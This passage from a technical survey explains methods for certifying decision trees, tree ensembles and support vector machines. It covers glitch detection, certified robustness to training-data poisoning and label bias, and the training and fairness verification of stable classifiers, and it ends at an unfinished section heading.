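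Counts are more useful for comparing models on the same regions. Naik and colleagues trained models on census data with different strengths of L1 regularisation, a penalty that leads to fewer splits. Stronger penalties reduced the number of sensitive regions but hardly affected predictive performance.

### Outputs that jump and return

If a university rejects applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65, and nothing else distinguishes them, something is probably wrong with its rule. In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) call this a glitch. A glitch consists of three inputs x⁻, x and x⁺ that differ in only one feature, with x between the other two, such that the output falls from x⁻ to x and then rises from x to x⁺, or rises and then falls. Its magnitude is the smaller of the two changes in output divided by the distance from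 x⁻ to x⁺.

The label changes only once at an ordinary decision boundary, so the boundary is not a glitch. A model whose output only rises as a feature increases has no glitch in that feature. A model whose output never changes faster than some rate L cannot have large glitches. If the outer two inputs are a distance d apart, the middle one is within d/2 of one of them, so the smaller jump in output is at most Ld/2. This bound doesn't help with tree ensembles, because their output changes in steps, which makes L infinite.

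In a tree ensemble, a glitch requires two thresholds a < b on the same feature, with x between them and the other inputs on either side. Both thresholds can come from a single tree, since a tree that tests a feature twice can return 0, then 1, then 0 as the feature rises, although Chandra and colleagues state that they must come from two different trees. Their proof that finding glitches is NP-complete, even for trees of depth 4, uses ensembles in any case.

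The tool Vikriti also works without abstract interpretation. It extends Kantchelian's mixed-integer formulation with three copies of the variables, one for each input, and with constraints on the order of the inputs and on the jumps. It can search for a glitch above a given magnitude or for the largest one. If the solver finishes without finding a glitch above the given magnitude, the model has none that large on any input.

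Vikriti finished within about an hour and a half for most models, on ensembles of up to 1,000 trees, depths of up to 8 and hundreds of features. On a model with 22 features, it determined whether each feature had a glitch in about 29 seconds on average, and found glitches in 12 of them. A solver for logical formulas settled none of the 22 within its limit of 5,000 seconds. All 15 models tested for their largest glitch had glitches. The search for the largest exceeded the same limit on 5 of them, but still returned the best glitch found so far.

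Glitches are rarer than failures of stability. Chandra and colleagues checked the neighborhood of each of 2,200 sampled test inputs for the 22-feature model and found that 258 inputs were unstable but only 34 had a glitch. Near 35 of the unstable inputs, the training data contained both labels, so a boundary there was to be expected.

Whether a glitch is an error depends on the subject matter. In a model that predicts breast cancer, the estimated risk fell sharply and then rose again as cell outlines became slightly more irregular. Three oncologists independently confirmed this as an anomaly. For other features, the real relationship may well rise and fall. The search also covers the whole input space, so a glitch may lie where no real input occurs. Chandra and colleagues suspect that most glitches arise where training data is scarce, but they have not yet tested this.

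## Can predictions be certified when the training data may have been tampered with?

The certificates described so far apply to a model that is already trained and cover attacks at prediction time. An attacker can also tamper with the training data, which is called poisoning. This is a realistic threat when the data comes from crowdsourcing or online repositories. Researchers have studied attackers who add a few training examples to get malware past a detector or to fool a face recognition system.

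A certifier against poisoning has to cover a set of training sets instead of a set of inputs, and the program it analyses is the learning algorithm. Let L(T) be the model that the algorithm L learns from the training set T, and let Δ(T) contain T and every other training set that might have been there without the tampering. The prediction for an input x is stable if

L(T′)(x) = L(T)(x) for every T′ in Δ(T)

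The input x does not change. Each proof covers one prediction, so certifying a test set takes one analysis per test input. As with attacks at prediction time, a stable prediction can still be wrong.

In *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (2019), Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni presented Antidote, a certifier of this kind for single decision trees. They believe it was the first for any type of machine learning model.

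### Which training sets Antidote covers

Antidote assumes that an attacker may have added up to n examples to T. Nobody knows which ones, so the clean training set could be T itself or whatever remains after removing at most n examples:

Δₙ(T) = { T′ ⊆ T : |T \ T′| ≤ n }

Training a tree on each of these sets soon becomes impossible. For 13 examples and n = 2 there are 92 sets, but for 1,000 examples and n = 10 there are about 10^23.

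A proof for Δₙ(T) shows that the attacker, if there was one, did not influence this prediction. It does not show that a clean training set would withstand n malicious examples added later, because the resulting larger sets are not in Δₙ(T).

### Learning one path instead of a tree

The usual algorithms grow a whole tree, but a single input follows only one path through it. Antidote therefore analyses a learner that builds only the path of x:

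1. If all remaining training examples have the same class, stop.
2. Choose the test that best separates the classes.
3. Keep only the training examples that fall on the same side of this test as x.
4. Repeat until the path reaches the maximum depth.

The prediction is the most common class among the remaining examples. The full tree would give x the same label, but Antidote doesn't have to represent a set of trees, which would be much harder than representing a set of training sets.

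To compare tests, the learner uses the Gini impurity. For a group S with class shares p₁, …, pₖ, it is

imp(S) = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

which is 0 if all examples in the group have the same class. A test splits the examples into two groups, and its score is the sum of the two impurities, each multiplied by the size of its group. The lowest score wins.

Antidote runs this learner on a pair ⟨T, n⟩, which stands for all the sets in Δₙ(T). The pair stores one ordinary training set and one number, however many sets it represents. The analysis repeats the following steps up to the maximum depth:

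1. For each test, compute a lower and an upper bound on its score.
2. Find the smallest upper bound. Keep every test whose lower bound does not exceed it, because each of these might be the best one for some set in Δₙ(T).
3. For each of these tests, keep only the examples on x's side. The number n stays the same, unless fewer than n examples are left.

Antidote also covers the case where the learner stops early. It then bounds the share of each class among the remaining examples. If the lower bound for one class exceeds the upper bound for every other class, the prediction is stable.

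### Ten messages, at most one of them malicious

As a made-up example, take ten messages, five spam and five good, and a tree with a single test. The learner can test whether a message contains a link or whether it has an attachment:

| Test | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Link | 5 spam, 1 good | 4 good |
| Attachment | 4 spam, 4 good | 1 spam, 1 good |

The input x has both a link and an attachment, and n = 1. Six messages contain a link, of which five are spam and one is good. The share of spam among them is 5/5 if the good message is missing and 4/5 if a spam message is missing. The share of spam therefore lies in [0.8, 1] and the share of good messages in [0, 0.2].

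With these intervals, Antidote bounds the impurity of the six messages. For spam, p(1 − p) lies in [0.8, 1]·[0, 0.2] = [0, 0.2], and for good messages the result is the same, so the impurity is in [0, 0.4]. The group has five or six messages, which gives [0, 2.4]. The four messages without a link are all good and add nothing. The scores of both tests are:

| Test | Score on all ten | True range for n = 1 | Antidote's range |
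|---|---|---|---|
| Link | 1.67 | [0, 1.67] | [0, 2.4] |
| Attachment | 5 | [4, 5] | [2.57, 9.22] |

Antidote's ranges do not overlap, so the learner always chooses the link test. This groups the input with the six messages that contain a link, where spam makes up at least 80%, so the label "spam" is stable.

Drews and colleagues first give a simpler formula for the share, dividing the range of the spam count by the range of the group size, which here gives [4, 5]/[5, 6] = [0.67, 1]. The share can't actually be as low as 0.67, because that would require a spam message to be missing from a group with no messages missing. Their tool uses the exact bounds, [0.8, 1].

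With exact bounds and two classes, the final check is whether the larger class leads by more than n examples, since the attacker may have contributed n examples to it. Spam leads by four in the example, so the group itself would pass for n up to 3.

Antidote nevertheless fails for n = 2. The scores now range over [0, 3] for the link test and [1.33, 11.11] for the attachment test. These ranges overlap, so Antidote has to consider both tests. Among the eight messages with an attachment, spam and good messages are tied, and the result is "don't know". The prediction is in fact stable, because whichever two messages are missing, the link test scores at most 1.67 and the attachment test scores at least 3.43 if it splits the messages at all.

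The scores lose precision because interval arithmetic treats p and 1 − p as unrelated, which is the same dependency problem that affects support vector machines. Interval arithmetic also bounds the two sides of a test separately, as if n examples could be missing from each side at once.

### Merging cases or keeping them apart

If several tests might be the best, x may end up with several different groups of examples. Joins, which silva avoids, therefore return. Antidote can merge two pairs into one:

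⟨T₁, n₁⟩ ⊔ ⟨T₂, n₂⟩ = ⟨T₁ ∪ T₂, max(|T₁ \ T₂| + n₂, |T₂ \ T₁| + n₁)⟩

The merged pair must allow for the true group being T₂, which lacks every example found only in T₁. Drews and colleagues give an example with nine training values, 0 to 4 and 7 to 10, and n = 1. The input is 4, and the possible tests are "at most 3" and "at most 4". The first test leaves the five values above 3, and the second leaves the five values up to 4, so both groups contain 4. Merging them produces a group of all nine examples, of which up to five may now be missing.

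Suppose each group has four examples of class + and one of class −, and the shared example is a +. Each group passes on its own, because + leads by three and at most one example may be missing. The merged group has seven + and two −, so + leads by five, but up to five examples may be missing, so the result is "don't know".

Antidote therefore has a second mode that keeps all the pairs in a list and continues the analysis separately for each. This mode can prove more, but the list can grow with every test on the path. On black-and-white images of the digits 1 and 7, with depth 3 and n = 64, it certified 52 of 100 test images, while the mode that merges cases certified only 15. The second mode took 32 seconds and 1,650 megabytes on average, compared with 0.7 seconds and 150 megabytes for the merging mode.

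Numerical features add another source of imprecision. The learner places its thresholds halfway between neighbouring values in the training data, so removing an example can create a new threshold. With the values 3, 4 and 7, the thresholds are 3.5 and 5.5, but without the 4 the only threshold is 5. To avoid listing every possibility, Antidote uses tests with an uncertain threshold, such as "at most some number from 4 up to 7". An input of 5 may pass or fail this test, so Antidote has to follow both outcomes.

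### What Antidote has proved

Drews and colleagues tested trees of depth 1 to 4 with a limit of one hour per analysis. These are average times with separate cases for trees of depth 3, when the attacker may have contributed about 0.5% of the training set:

| Dataset | Training examples | Features | Accuracy at depth 3 % | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 120 | 4 | 90.0 | 0.1 s |
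| Mammographic masses | 664 | 5 | 81.9 | 0.2 s |
| Breast cancer | 456 | 30 | 92.9 | 26 s |
| MNIST, 1 against 7, black and white | 13,007 | 784 | 97.8 | 32 s |
| MNIST, 1 against 7, greyscale | 13,007 | 784 | 98.3 | over 1 hour |

The greyscale images exceeded the limit even at 0.05%. At depth 2, however, Antidote certified 38 of 100 greyscale images for n = 64, which covers more than 10^174 training sets, in about 800 seconds each. For one image of a 7, Antidote proved in 90 seconds that the label does not depend on any 192 of the training examples (about 1.5%).

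The separate analysis became much slower as the trees grew deeper. On the black-and-white images with n = 64, it took 0.3 seconds at depth 1, 0.5 at depth 2, 32 at depth 3 and 933 at depth 4. The merged analysis always finished within the time limit, taking at most 232 seconds, but it became less effective with depth. At depth 4 and n = 128, it certified one image, while the separate analysis always ran out of time.

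A deeper tree can be easier to certify. On the Iris data, a tree of depth 1 has a leaf with equal numbers of two kinds of flower, so a single training example can decide the label for every flower that reaches it. A second test separates the two kinds, which makes the predictions more stable.

All these results are for single, shallow trees. To certify a forest, the certifier would have to cover every tree's training at once, including the random choices. Antidote's learner, by contrast, makes random choices only to break ties.

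### Missing examples and wrong labels

Training data can be distorted without an attacker. A survey may have skipped poor neighbourhoods, or managers may have given women unfairly low ratings. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021), in *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees*, extended Antidote to such cases. In their tool, Antidote-P, the user describes the suspected distortion by combining three building blocks:

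- missing data: the correct training set has up to m further examples
- flipped labels: up to l examples have the wrong label
- fake data: up to k examples do not belong there, as in the original Antidote

The user can restrict each block to a group, such as women with a negative rating. If a numerical feature can take any value, there are infinitely many possible missing examples, so Δ(T) is infinite. This doesn't make the analysis harder, because the class shares depend only on the number of examples in each class.

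For a group of |T| examples, c of which have a given class, the share of that class lies in these ranges:

| Distortion | Range of the share | 5 spam and 1 good, one change |
|---|---|---|
| m missing | [c/(\|T\| + m), (c + m)/(\|T\| + m)] | [0.71, 0.86] |
| l flipped | [(c − l)/\|T\|, (c + l)/\|T\|] | [0.67, 1] |
| k fake | [(c − k)/(\|T\| − k), c/(\|T\| − k)] | [0.8, 1] |

The last two rows assume that each class has enough examples to flip or remove. A missing or fake example changes one class's lead over the other by one, but a flipped label changes it by two. The six messages withstand three missing or three fake examples, but only one flipped label, because two flips produce a tie.

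If the data can be wrong only for one group, the range of possible values may extend in only one direction from the observed value. In an example from Meyer and colleagues, five job applicants have a test score above 3, and the company accepted four of them. If the only possible error is that it wrongly rejected the fifth, who is Black, the correct share of acceptances lies in [0.8, 1].

They tested Antidote-P on survey data about drug use, on the COMPAS data about whether criminal defendants reoffend, and on census data about income. The trees have depth 1 for the first two datasets and depth 2 for the census data, and their accuracies are 76%, 64% and 83%. The table shows the percentage of test inputs that Antidote-P certified, depending on how much of the training set may be affected:

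| Dataset and distortion | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use, missing | 94.5 | 94.5 | 85.1 |
| Drug use, flipped | 94.5 | 92.1 | 7.1 |
| COMPAS, missing | 81.9 | 45.3 | 9.2 |
| COMPAS, flipped | 71.5 | 20.6 | 3.0 |
| COMPAS, flipped only for Black people with a positive label | 81.9 | 50.5 | 24.2 |
| Census, missing | 86.9 | 60.9 | out of memory |
| Census, flipped | 72.9 | 34.8 | out of memory |
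| Census, flipped only for women with a negative label | 97.0 | 71.0 | 25.8 |

One percent of the training set is about 12 examples for drug use, 46 for COMPAS and 325 for the census data. Some of the percentages drop sharply, such as from 85.1% at 0.7% flipped labels to 7.1% at 1.0% on the drug data. This is probably because a tree of depth 1 has only two leaves. Certification succeeds or fails together for all inputs with the same answers to the possible tests, so a large group can lose certification at once.

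Far fewer predictions can be certified for deeper trees. With 0.1% of labels flipped in the drug data, the certified share falls from 94.5% at depth 1 to 83.8% at depth 2 and 8.5% at depth 3. Meyer and colleagues explain that all the distorted examples may lie on the same side of a test, so if the test halves the training set, a distortion of 0.1% can become 0.2% of the half that x reaches. The analysis also needs much more time and memory as the share of flipped labels grows. On the census data, analyzing an input took 0.6 seconds for 0.1% flipped labels, but 5,200 seconds and 60 gigabytes for 0.6%.

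They also searched for real failures by flipping labels at random 10,000 times for 100 COMPAS inputs. With 1% of the labels flipped, they found flips that changed the prediction for 15 inputs. Antidote-P certified 3% of the test set at this level, so about four fifths of the inputs remain undecided. Random flipping is a weak attack, and a deliberate one might well change the predictions for more of these inputs.

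Certification rates also differed by race and sex. With 0.4% of labels flipped on COMPAS, Antidote-P certified the predictions for 50.4% of White women, 38.8% of White men and no Black people. At 3%, the random search changed the predictions for half of the Black women, 37% of the Black men, 29% of the White women and 27% of the White men. Meyer and colleagues conclude that the disparity comes from the data, not from the certifier's imprecision. The search results support this, but the search used only 100 people, so each group was small.

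The result depends heavily on which distortion the user assumes. If only the labels of Black people whom the police unfairly targeted are wrong, a gap remains at higher levels. At levels of 1.1% and above, Antidote-P certified 32.9% of White people and no Black people. If only the labels of White people whom the police overlooked are wrong, the gap nearly disappears. The proof holds only if the user's assumption is true, which the certifier cannot check.

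### Exact certificates for flipped labels in kernel machines

Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) compute exactly how many flipped training labels a prediction from a support vector machine or related model can withstand, in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*. They assume the attacker can change training labels but cannot change features or add examples. They solve the attacker's optimisation problem directly instead of using abstract interpretation.

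Label flips are hard to certify against because the weights αᵢ of a support vector machine depend on the labels, so one flip can change the weights of all training points. An earlier method, LabelCert (Sabanayagam et al., 2025), encodes both the flips and the training in one mixed-integer program. It is exact but can handle only a few hundred training examples.

The new method, ScaLabelCert, avoids this problem by restricting how the machine is trained. Training keeps every weight between 0 and a limit C. Without the constant b, it minimises

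−Σᵢ αᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼyᵢyⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ)

If αᵢ grows, this expression changes at the rate Σⱼ αⱼyᵢyⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) − 1, which is at most C·Σⱼ|k(xᵢ, xⱼ)| − 1. If C is so small that this bound is never positive, raising a weight never makes the result worse. All weights then equal C, whatever the labels are, and the classifier is simply

C(x) = sign( Σᵢ yᵢ k(xᵢ, x) )

Each training point now votes for its own class with a weight equal to its similarity to x. Flipping a label reverses only that point's vote, so the best attack first flips the highest-weight votes for the predicted class.

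Suppose that six training points contribute 4, 3, 3, 2, −1 and −1 to the predicted class, a total of 10. Flipping the first point's label lowers the total to 2, which leaves the prediction unchanged. Flipping the second as well lowers it to −4, which changes the prediction. The prediction therefore withstands exactly one flip, and these two flips are a smallest possible attack. Finding them requires little more than sorting the contributions.

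With several classes, ScaLabelCert computes the fewest flips that would put every other class ahead of the predicted one, taking each class separately, and uses the smallest of these numbers. Each comparison can ignore the remaining classes, because if one of them is predicted instead, the prediction has still changed. The certificate is therefore exact for several classes too, unlike SAVer's vote count.

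Antidote must track a learner whose choices depend on the data, and it loses precision wherever those choices are uncertain. ScaLabelCert has no such choices to track, but it covers only models in which the labels have this simple effect. That restriction is severe because it requires a small C. With 10,000 training points and an average similarity of 0.1, for example, C must be at most about 0.001. Every training point then becomes a support vector with the same weight, so training no longer selects the points that matter. Mohgaonkar and colleagues acknowledge that this choice of C may not give the best accuracy on clean data, but report that accuracy remains competitive.

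The same sorting method works for kernel ridge regression, even when C is not small, because the score is always a weighted sum of the labels with weights that depend only on the features. However, computing the weights involves the similarities between all pairs of training points, which takes a lot of computation for large training sets.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues applied ScaLabelCert to CIFAR-10, using image features that another network had learned without labels. It certified some correct predictions against 1,000 flipped labels, or 2% of the training set. They also present the results as certificates for neural networks, because a network with infinitely wide layers behaves like a kernel machine with a particular kernel. A real network's output only approaches the kernel machine's as its layers get wider, so the certificate is not exact for real networks.

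Their experiments also cast doubt on a common defence, which splits the training data into many parts, trains a model on each and combines the models' votes. A flipped label can then affect only one vote. The usual certificate assumes that one flip is always enough to change that vote, so it favours using many parts. When they used the exact number of flips each model withstands, ten parts certified a median of 219 flips on CIFAR-10 with kernel regression, compared with 173 for 1,000 parts. For several kinds of model, a single model trained on all the data outperformed the vote.

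## Can certifiers help to train models, check fairness and explain features?

silva can check one input against a small decision tree in less than a tenth of a millisecond, so a training algorithm can afford to run it on thousands of candidate trees. Certifiers have two further uses. A proof of stability can double as a proof of fairness, and the affine form that SAVer computes for a support vector machine gives an estimate of how much each feature matters.

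### Breeding stable trees

The usual tree learner can't judge stability by picking one test at a time, because stability depends on the whole tree. For example, a tree might return a if x₁ ≤ 0, and otherwise return b if x₂ ≤ 0 and a if x₂ > 0. When x₁ is in [−1, 1] and x₂ is in [−1, 0], the subtree that tests x₂ always returns b, but the whole tree returns a for some inputs and b for others.

Ranzato and Zanella (2021), in *Genetic Adversarial Training of Decision Trees*, presented Meta-Silvae, which judges only complete trees. It is a genetic algorithm, meaning that it keeps a population of candidates, combines the better ones and changes some at random. A tree's fitness is

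φ = 0.9 · accuracy + 0.1 · stability

with both shares measured on the training set. The algorithm works like this:

1. Start with a population of trees that each consist of a single leaf.
2. Copy the fittest tree unchanged into the next generation.
3. Draw two parents at random, with probabilities proportional to their fitness.
4. Replace a random subtree of the first parent with a random subtree of the second, and remove any branch that no input can reach any more.
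5. With a certain probability, mutate the result by turning a leaf into a new test. In a second mode, the mutation may instead prune a subtree.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the next generation is full, then return to step 2. After a set number of generations, output the fittest tree.

To find a leaf to mutate, the algorithm walks down from the root and prefers branches whose training examples have mixed classes. It tries several tests at that leaf and keeps the one that gives the whole tree the highest fitness. Each trial requires silva to certify the tree again on the training set, so a setting limits how many tests the algorithm tries at once.

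silva's completeness matters for this purpose. With an incomplete certifier, the fitness would also reward trees for being easy to analyse, whereas silva measures exactly how many training inputs are stable. The weights matter too. If only stability counted, the algorithm would always produce a tree with a constant output, which is perfectly stable and usually useless.

Ranzato and Zanella compared Meta-Silvae with ordinary random forests on 11 datasets. They chose the forests' size and depth to maximise the same φ. These are nine of the results, with ε as a percentage of each feature's range:

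| Dataset | ε % | Accuracy %, forest | Accuracy %, Meta-Silvae | Stability %, forest | Stability %, Meta-Silvae | Leaves, forest | Leaves, Meta-Silvae |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 33.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 10.2 | 89.1 | 641 | 4 |
| Cod-RNA | 2.5 | 97.9 | 95.6 | 62.3 | 89.9 | 89,757 | 85 |
| Collision detection | 10 | 94.8 | 87.5 | 21.0 | 45.4 | 39,678 | 96 |
| Diabetes | 5 | 78.6 | 76.0 | 20.8 | 68.8 | 2,583 | 83 |
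| Electric drive sensors | 1 | 99.9 | 94.7 | 22.2 | 57.4 | 15,704 | 150 |
| Wine | 10 | 94.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 68.0 | 220 | 15 |
| MNIST, 1 against 5 | 30.2 | 99.8 | 97.9 | 19.0 | 94.0 | 3,231 | 30 |
| MNIST | 11.8 | 94.9 | 95.6 | 0.0 | 81.7 | 45,268 | 133,652 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 86.4 | 86.4 | 0.0 | 46.9 | 47,549 | 119,986 |

Across the 11 datasets, average stability rose from 19.8% to 74.0%, while average accuracy fell from 94.7% to 92.9%. On most datasets, a single small tree was enough. For the full MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Meta-Silvae trained forests of 50 trees. These took about an hour to train on a cluster and had more than twice as many leaves as the ordinary forests.

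Ordinary forests are an easy opponent, because nothing in their training aims at stability. Ranzato and Zanella also compared Meta-Silvae with two methods from 2019 for training robust boosted trees, one by Chen, Zhang, Boning and Hsieh and one by Andriushchenko and Hein. These are the percentages of test inputs on which the models are robust, against the same attackers as before:

| Dataset | Chen and others | Andriushchenko and Hein | Meta-Silvae |
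|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 86.9 | 93.4 | 89.1 |
| Cod-RNA | 75.8 | 78.7 | 88.3 |
| Diabetes | 59.7 | 64.3 | 59.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 34.9 | 76.8 | 44.8 |
| MNIST, 1 against 5 | 97.1 | 98.7 | 93.1 |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | 93.1 | 96.2 | 88.1 |

Andriushchenko and Hein's models are more robust on five of the six datasets, including by 32 points on Fashion-MNIST. All three methods have nearly the same average accuracy, between 91.7% and 92.3%. Ranzato and Zanella note that the methods also have almost the same average φ. However, φ gives robustness so little weight that even the 32-point gap on Fashion-MNIST changes it by only about 0.03.

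Meta-Silvae's clearest advantage is that it can produce much smaller models. Its model for telling the digits 1 and 5 apart has 30 leaves, while Andriushchenko and Hein's has 3,258. On Fashion-MNIST and the diabetes data, however, Meta-Silvae's models are slightly larger.

The rivals' figures come from Andriushchenko and Hein's paper, not from silva, so the comparison uses results from different certifiers. Ranzato and Zanella explain that silva cannot compute the robustness of boosted trees, although they had used it to certify other boosted models a year earlier.

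The outcome of training also depends on chance. When Ranzato and Zanella repeated the training 1,000 times per dataset with different random numbers, accuracy mostly stayed within 5% of the median. But stability varied widely on radar data from the ionosphere, where a quarter of the trees were stable on less than 30% of the inputs and half were stable on at least 65%. Training a single tree took at most about two minutes, so a user can reduce the risk of getting an unstable one by training several and keeping the best.

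Several later methods have returned to choosing one test at a time, but with a criterion that accounts for attacks. *Cultivating Archipelago of Forests* (2024) lists GROOT, which adapts the Gini impurity to perturbed inputs, and FPRDT, which directly minimises the error under attack. Żychowski, Perrault and Mańdziuk evolve two populations side by side, one of trees and one of perturbations selected to defeat them. The evolved perturbations can miss an attack that a complete certifier would find, but this approach can pursue other goals. *Coevolutionary Algorithm for Building Robust Decision Trees under Minimax Regret* (2023) minimises the largest regret, where regret is the gap between a tree's performance under a perturbation and the best performance any tree could achieve under it. Methods that rely on special properties of accuracy under attack cannot optimise this directly.

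### Ensembles that are easy to certify

Meta-Silvae keeps certification fast mainly by training single trees. Ensembles are often more accurate, but certifying them is NP-hard in general. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* avoids the hard cases by training only ensembles whose trees an attacker has to attack separately. This removes the main cause of silva's long running times, though the method does not use abstract interpretation.

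Suppose the attacker can move each feature by at most k. The attacker can push a value across either of two thresholds on the same feature only if the value is within k of both, so the thresholds must be at most 2k apart. An ensemble is large-spread if thresholds on the same feature in different trees are always more than 2k apart. Thresholds within one tree can be any distance apart.

For example, suppose k = 0.2, and one tree tests x₁ at 0.3 and another at 0.8. If x₁ is 0.4, the attacker can move it anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6, which can affect only the first tree. If x₁ is 0.7, the range is 0.5 to 0.9, which can affect only the second. For any input, the attacker can use each feature against at most one tree, so attacks on different trees use different features and never conflict.

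If the trees vote between two classes, certification becomes simple:

1. For each tree that votes for the predicted class, find the smallest change that reverses its vote. This takes one walk through the tree.
2. Sort these changes by size.
3. Combine the smallest ones until the predicted class loses its majority, and compare the total with the attacker's budget.

Suppose four of five trees vote "spam", and reversing their votes takes Euclidean changes of 0.03, 0.04, 0.1 and 0.2. An attacker has to reverse two votes. The two smallest changes affect different features, so their combined length is √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. The prediction is therefore stable under any smaller change, and showing this requires no search through leaf combinations.

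Calzavara and colleagues extend the idea from majority votes to boosted trees in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024). Verification against an L∞ attacker remains easy for two classes. As with trees that share no features, silva's first and quickest bound would be exact without any splitting.

A limit on the total change makes boosted trees harder to certify. In each tree, the attacker can choose among score reductions that require different amounts of change, and has to find the best combination within the limit. This is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard even if each tree has only one test, on a feature no other tree uses. Majority voting avoids this problem because every reversed vote counts the same, so the attacker does best by reversing the votes that require the least change.

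The spread condition restricts what the ensemble can learn. If features run from 0 to 1, at most three trees can test the same feature when k = 0.2, and about 50 can when k = 0.01. Because this limit applies to each feature separately, it should matter little for pictures with hundreds of pixels and more for a medical table with eight columns. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* enforces the condition by pruning and describes the loss of predictive power as limited.

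### Fairness as a kind of stability

Individual fairness, which Dwork and others formulated in 2012, requires a classifier to treat similar people similarly. Group fairness compares whole groups, for example by requiring a bank to approve the same share of men as of women, so it guarantees nothing to a particular applicant.

A precise definition of individual fairness must specify who counts as similar. Let P(x) contain everyone similar to the person x, for instance all applicants with nearly the same income and age but any sex. The classifier is fair to x if it gives everyone in P(x) the same label. This is the definition of stability with P(x) as the perturbation region, so a certifier for stability also certifies individual fairness.

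In *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers*, Ranzato and colleagues consider four kinds of similarity:

- noise: certain numerical features may differ by up to 0.3 standard deviations, which for age in their census data is about four years
- category: sensitive attributes may differ freely, for example gender in the census data or race in the COMPAS data
- noise and category: both kinds of difference count
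- conditional: the permitted difference depends on the person, for example 2.6 years of age for people up to 37 and 5.3 years for older people

In all four cases, silva can represent the region exactly with boxes for the numerical features and the one-hot domain for the categories.

They then put fairness in place of stability in Meta-Silvae's fitness and called the result FATT, for fairness-aware tree training. FATT produced single trees, because forests brought no significant benefit. This table compares them with ordinary random forests. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, and fairness refers to noise and category together:

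| Dataset | Balanced accuracy %, forest | Balanced accuracy %, FATT | Fairness %, forest | Fairness %, FATT | Leaves, forest | Leaves, FATT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 70.3 | 61.9 | 77.5 | 95.2 | 1,427 | 43 |
| COMPAS | 66.2 | 63.8 | 30.9 | 86.0 | 147,219 | 75 |
| Crime rates | 81.0 | 79.4 | 32.1 | 75.2 | 14,148 | 11 |
| German credit | 63.6 | 52.5 | 90.0 | 99.5 | 5,743 | 2 |
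| Health | 83.3 | 73.6 | 2.9 | 97.0 | 2,558,676 | 84 |

On average, fairness rises from 46.7% to 90.6%. Ranzato and colleagues report the loss as 3.6 points of accuracy, but balanced accuracy falls by 6.6 points. The difference matters because a classifier that gives everyone the same label is perfectly fair and would be 75.4% accurate on the census data, but its balanced accuracy would be only 50%. The German credit tree is close to such a classifier, with a single test and a balanced accuracy of 52.5%, so its 99.5% fairness is unimpressive.

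For differences in category alone, the FATT trees reach 100% on four datasets and 99.99% on the fifth. A tree can achieve this by never testing the sensitive attribute, but it may still test a closely related feature, such as a postcode, and this definition of fairness does not detect that. The improvement for noise alone, from 58.5% to 90.6%, is harder to achieve.

Part of the gain comes from the small size of the trees. Ranzato and colleagues also trained single trees in the ordinary way, and then again with the depth and minimum leaf size that FATT had arrived at:

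| Kind of tree | Accuracy % | Fairness % | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.7 | 52.3 | 572 |
| Ordinary, with FATT's size limits | 76.8 | 70.0 | 43 |
| FATT | 74.9 | 90.6 | 43 |

On average, limiting tree size without using a certifier during training achieves almost half of FATT's improvement in fairness over ordinary trees, but this varies between datasets. On COMPAS, the size limits changed nothing, and fairness stayed at 22.3%, compared with 86.0% for FATT.

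One of the forest's figures on the crime data can't be exact. The forest is reported as fair to 31.8% of the communities for noise but to 32.1% for noise and category together, although any community that meets the second requirement also meets the first. The difference is one community out of 399. Certification took two seconds per community on average, so timeouts may be the reason.

All these percentages concern the people or communities in a test set. *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers* (2022) addresses whether a tree classifier is fair globally.

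### Fairness proofs for support vector machines

*Abstract Interpretation-Based Feature Importance for SVMs* (Pal, Ranzato and colleagues, 2022) extends the same fairness check to support vector machines by adding a one-hot domain to SAVer. For each category, the domain stores two numbers, the value if the category is absent and the value if it is present. These start as 0 and 1. Computing x² − 3x + 1 from them gives the pair (1, −1), which is exact. Interval arithmetic would start from [0, 1] and give [−2, 2].

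SAVer loses some precision at the end, when it turns each pair back into an interval and adds the intervals. Suppose three categories contribute either −1, 3 and 3 or 2, 3 and 2 to the score. The true sums are 5 and 7, but the intervals add up to [4, 8] because they don't record which values occur together.

The new domain still made a large difference for Gaussian kernels. These are the percentages of people for whom SAVer proved that a change of gender (or of race, for COMPAS) cannot change the decision, from the later version of the work by Pal, Ranzato and colleagues, *Abstract Interpretation-based Feature Importance for Support Vector Machines*:

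| Dataset | Affine forms alone | With the one-hot domain |
|---|---|---|
| Census income | 42.4 | 97.9 |
| COMPAS | 71.6 | 97.5 |
| German credit | 0.0 | 82.0 |

The later version also allows numerical features to vary by 5% of their range at the same time. It gives a lower bound on fairness from proofs and an upper bound from a search for counterexamples, that is, for similar people who receive different decisions:

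| Dataset | Linear kernel | Gaussian kernel | Polynomial kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 91.6 | 92.2 to 95.4 | 0.03 to 89.5 |
| COMPAS | 94.9 | 89.3 to 93.0 | 0.1 to 71.4 |
| German credit | 81.5 | 0 to 84.0 | 10.0 to 76.0 |

The two bounds are equal for linear kernels, so these figures are exact. For the Gaussian kernel on the census data, another table in the paper gives a lower bound of 95.4, which would make the bounds equal there too. For polynomial kernels, the analysis is mostly inconclusive.

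The German figures also show why it matters to vary everything at once. With the linear kernel, at most 25 of the 200 applicants fail the check for numerical changes and at most 11 fail the check for gender. But 37 fail when both can change, so there is at least one applicant whose decision withstands each change alone and not the two together. (The paper's formula for the combined similarity allows only one kind of change at a time, which does not fit these numbers.)

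### Searching for a counterexample

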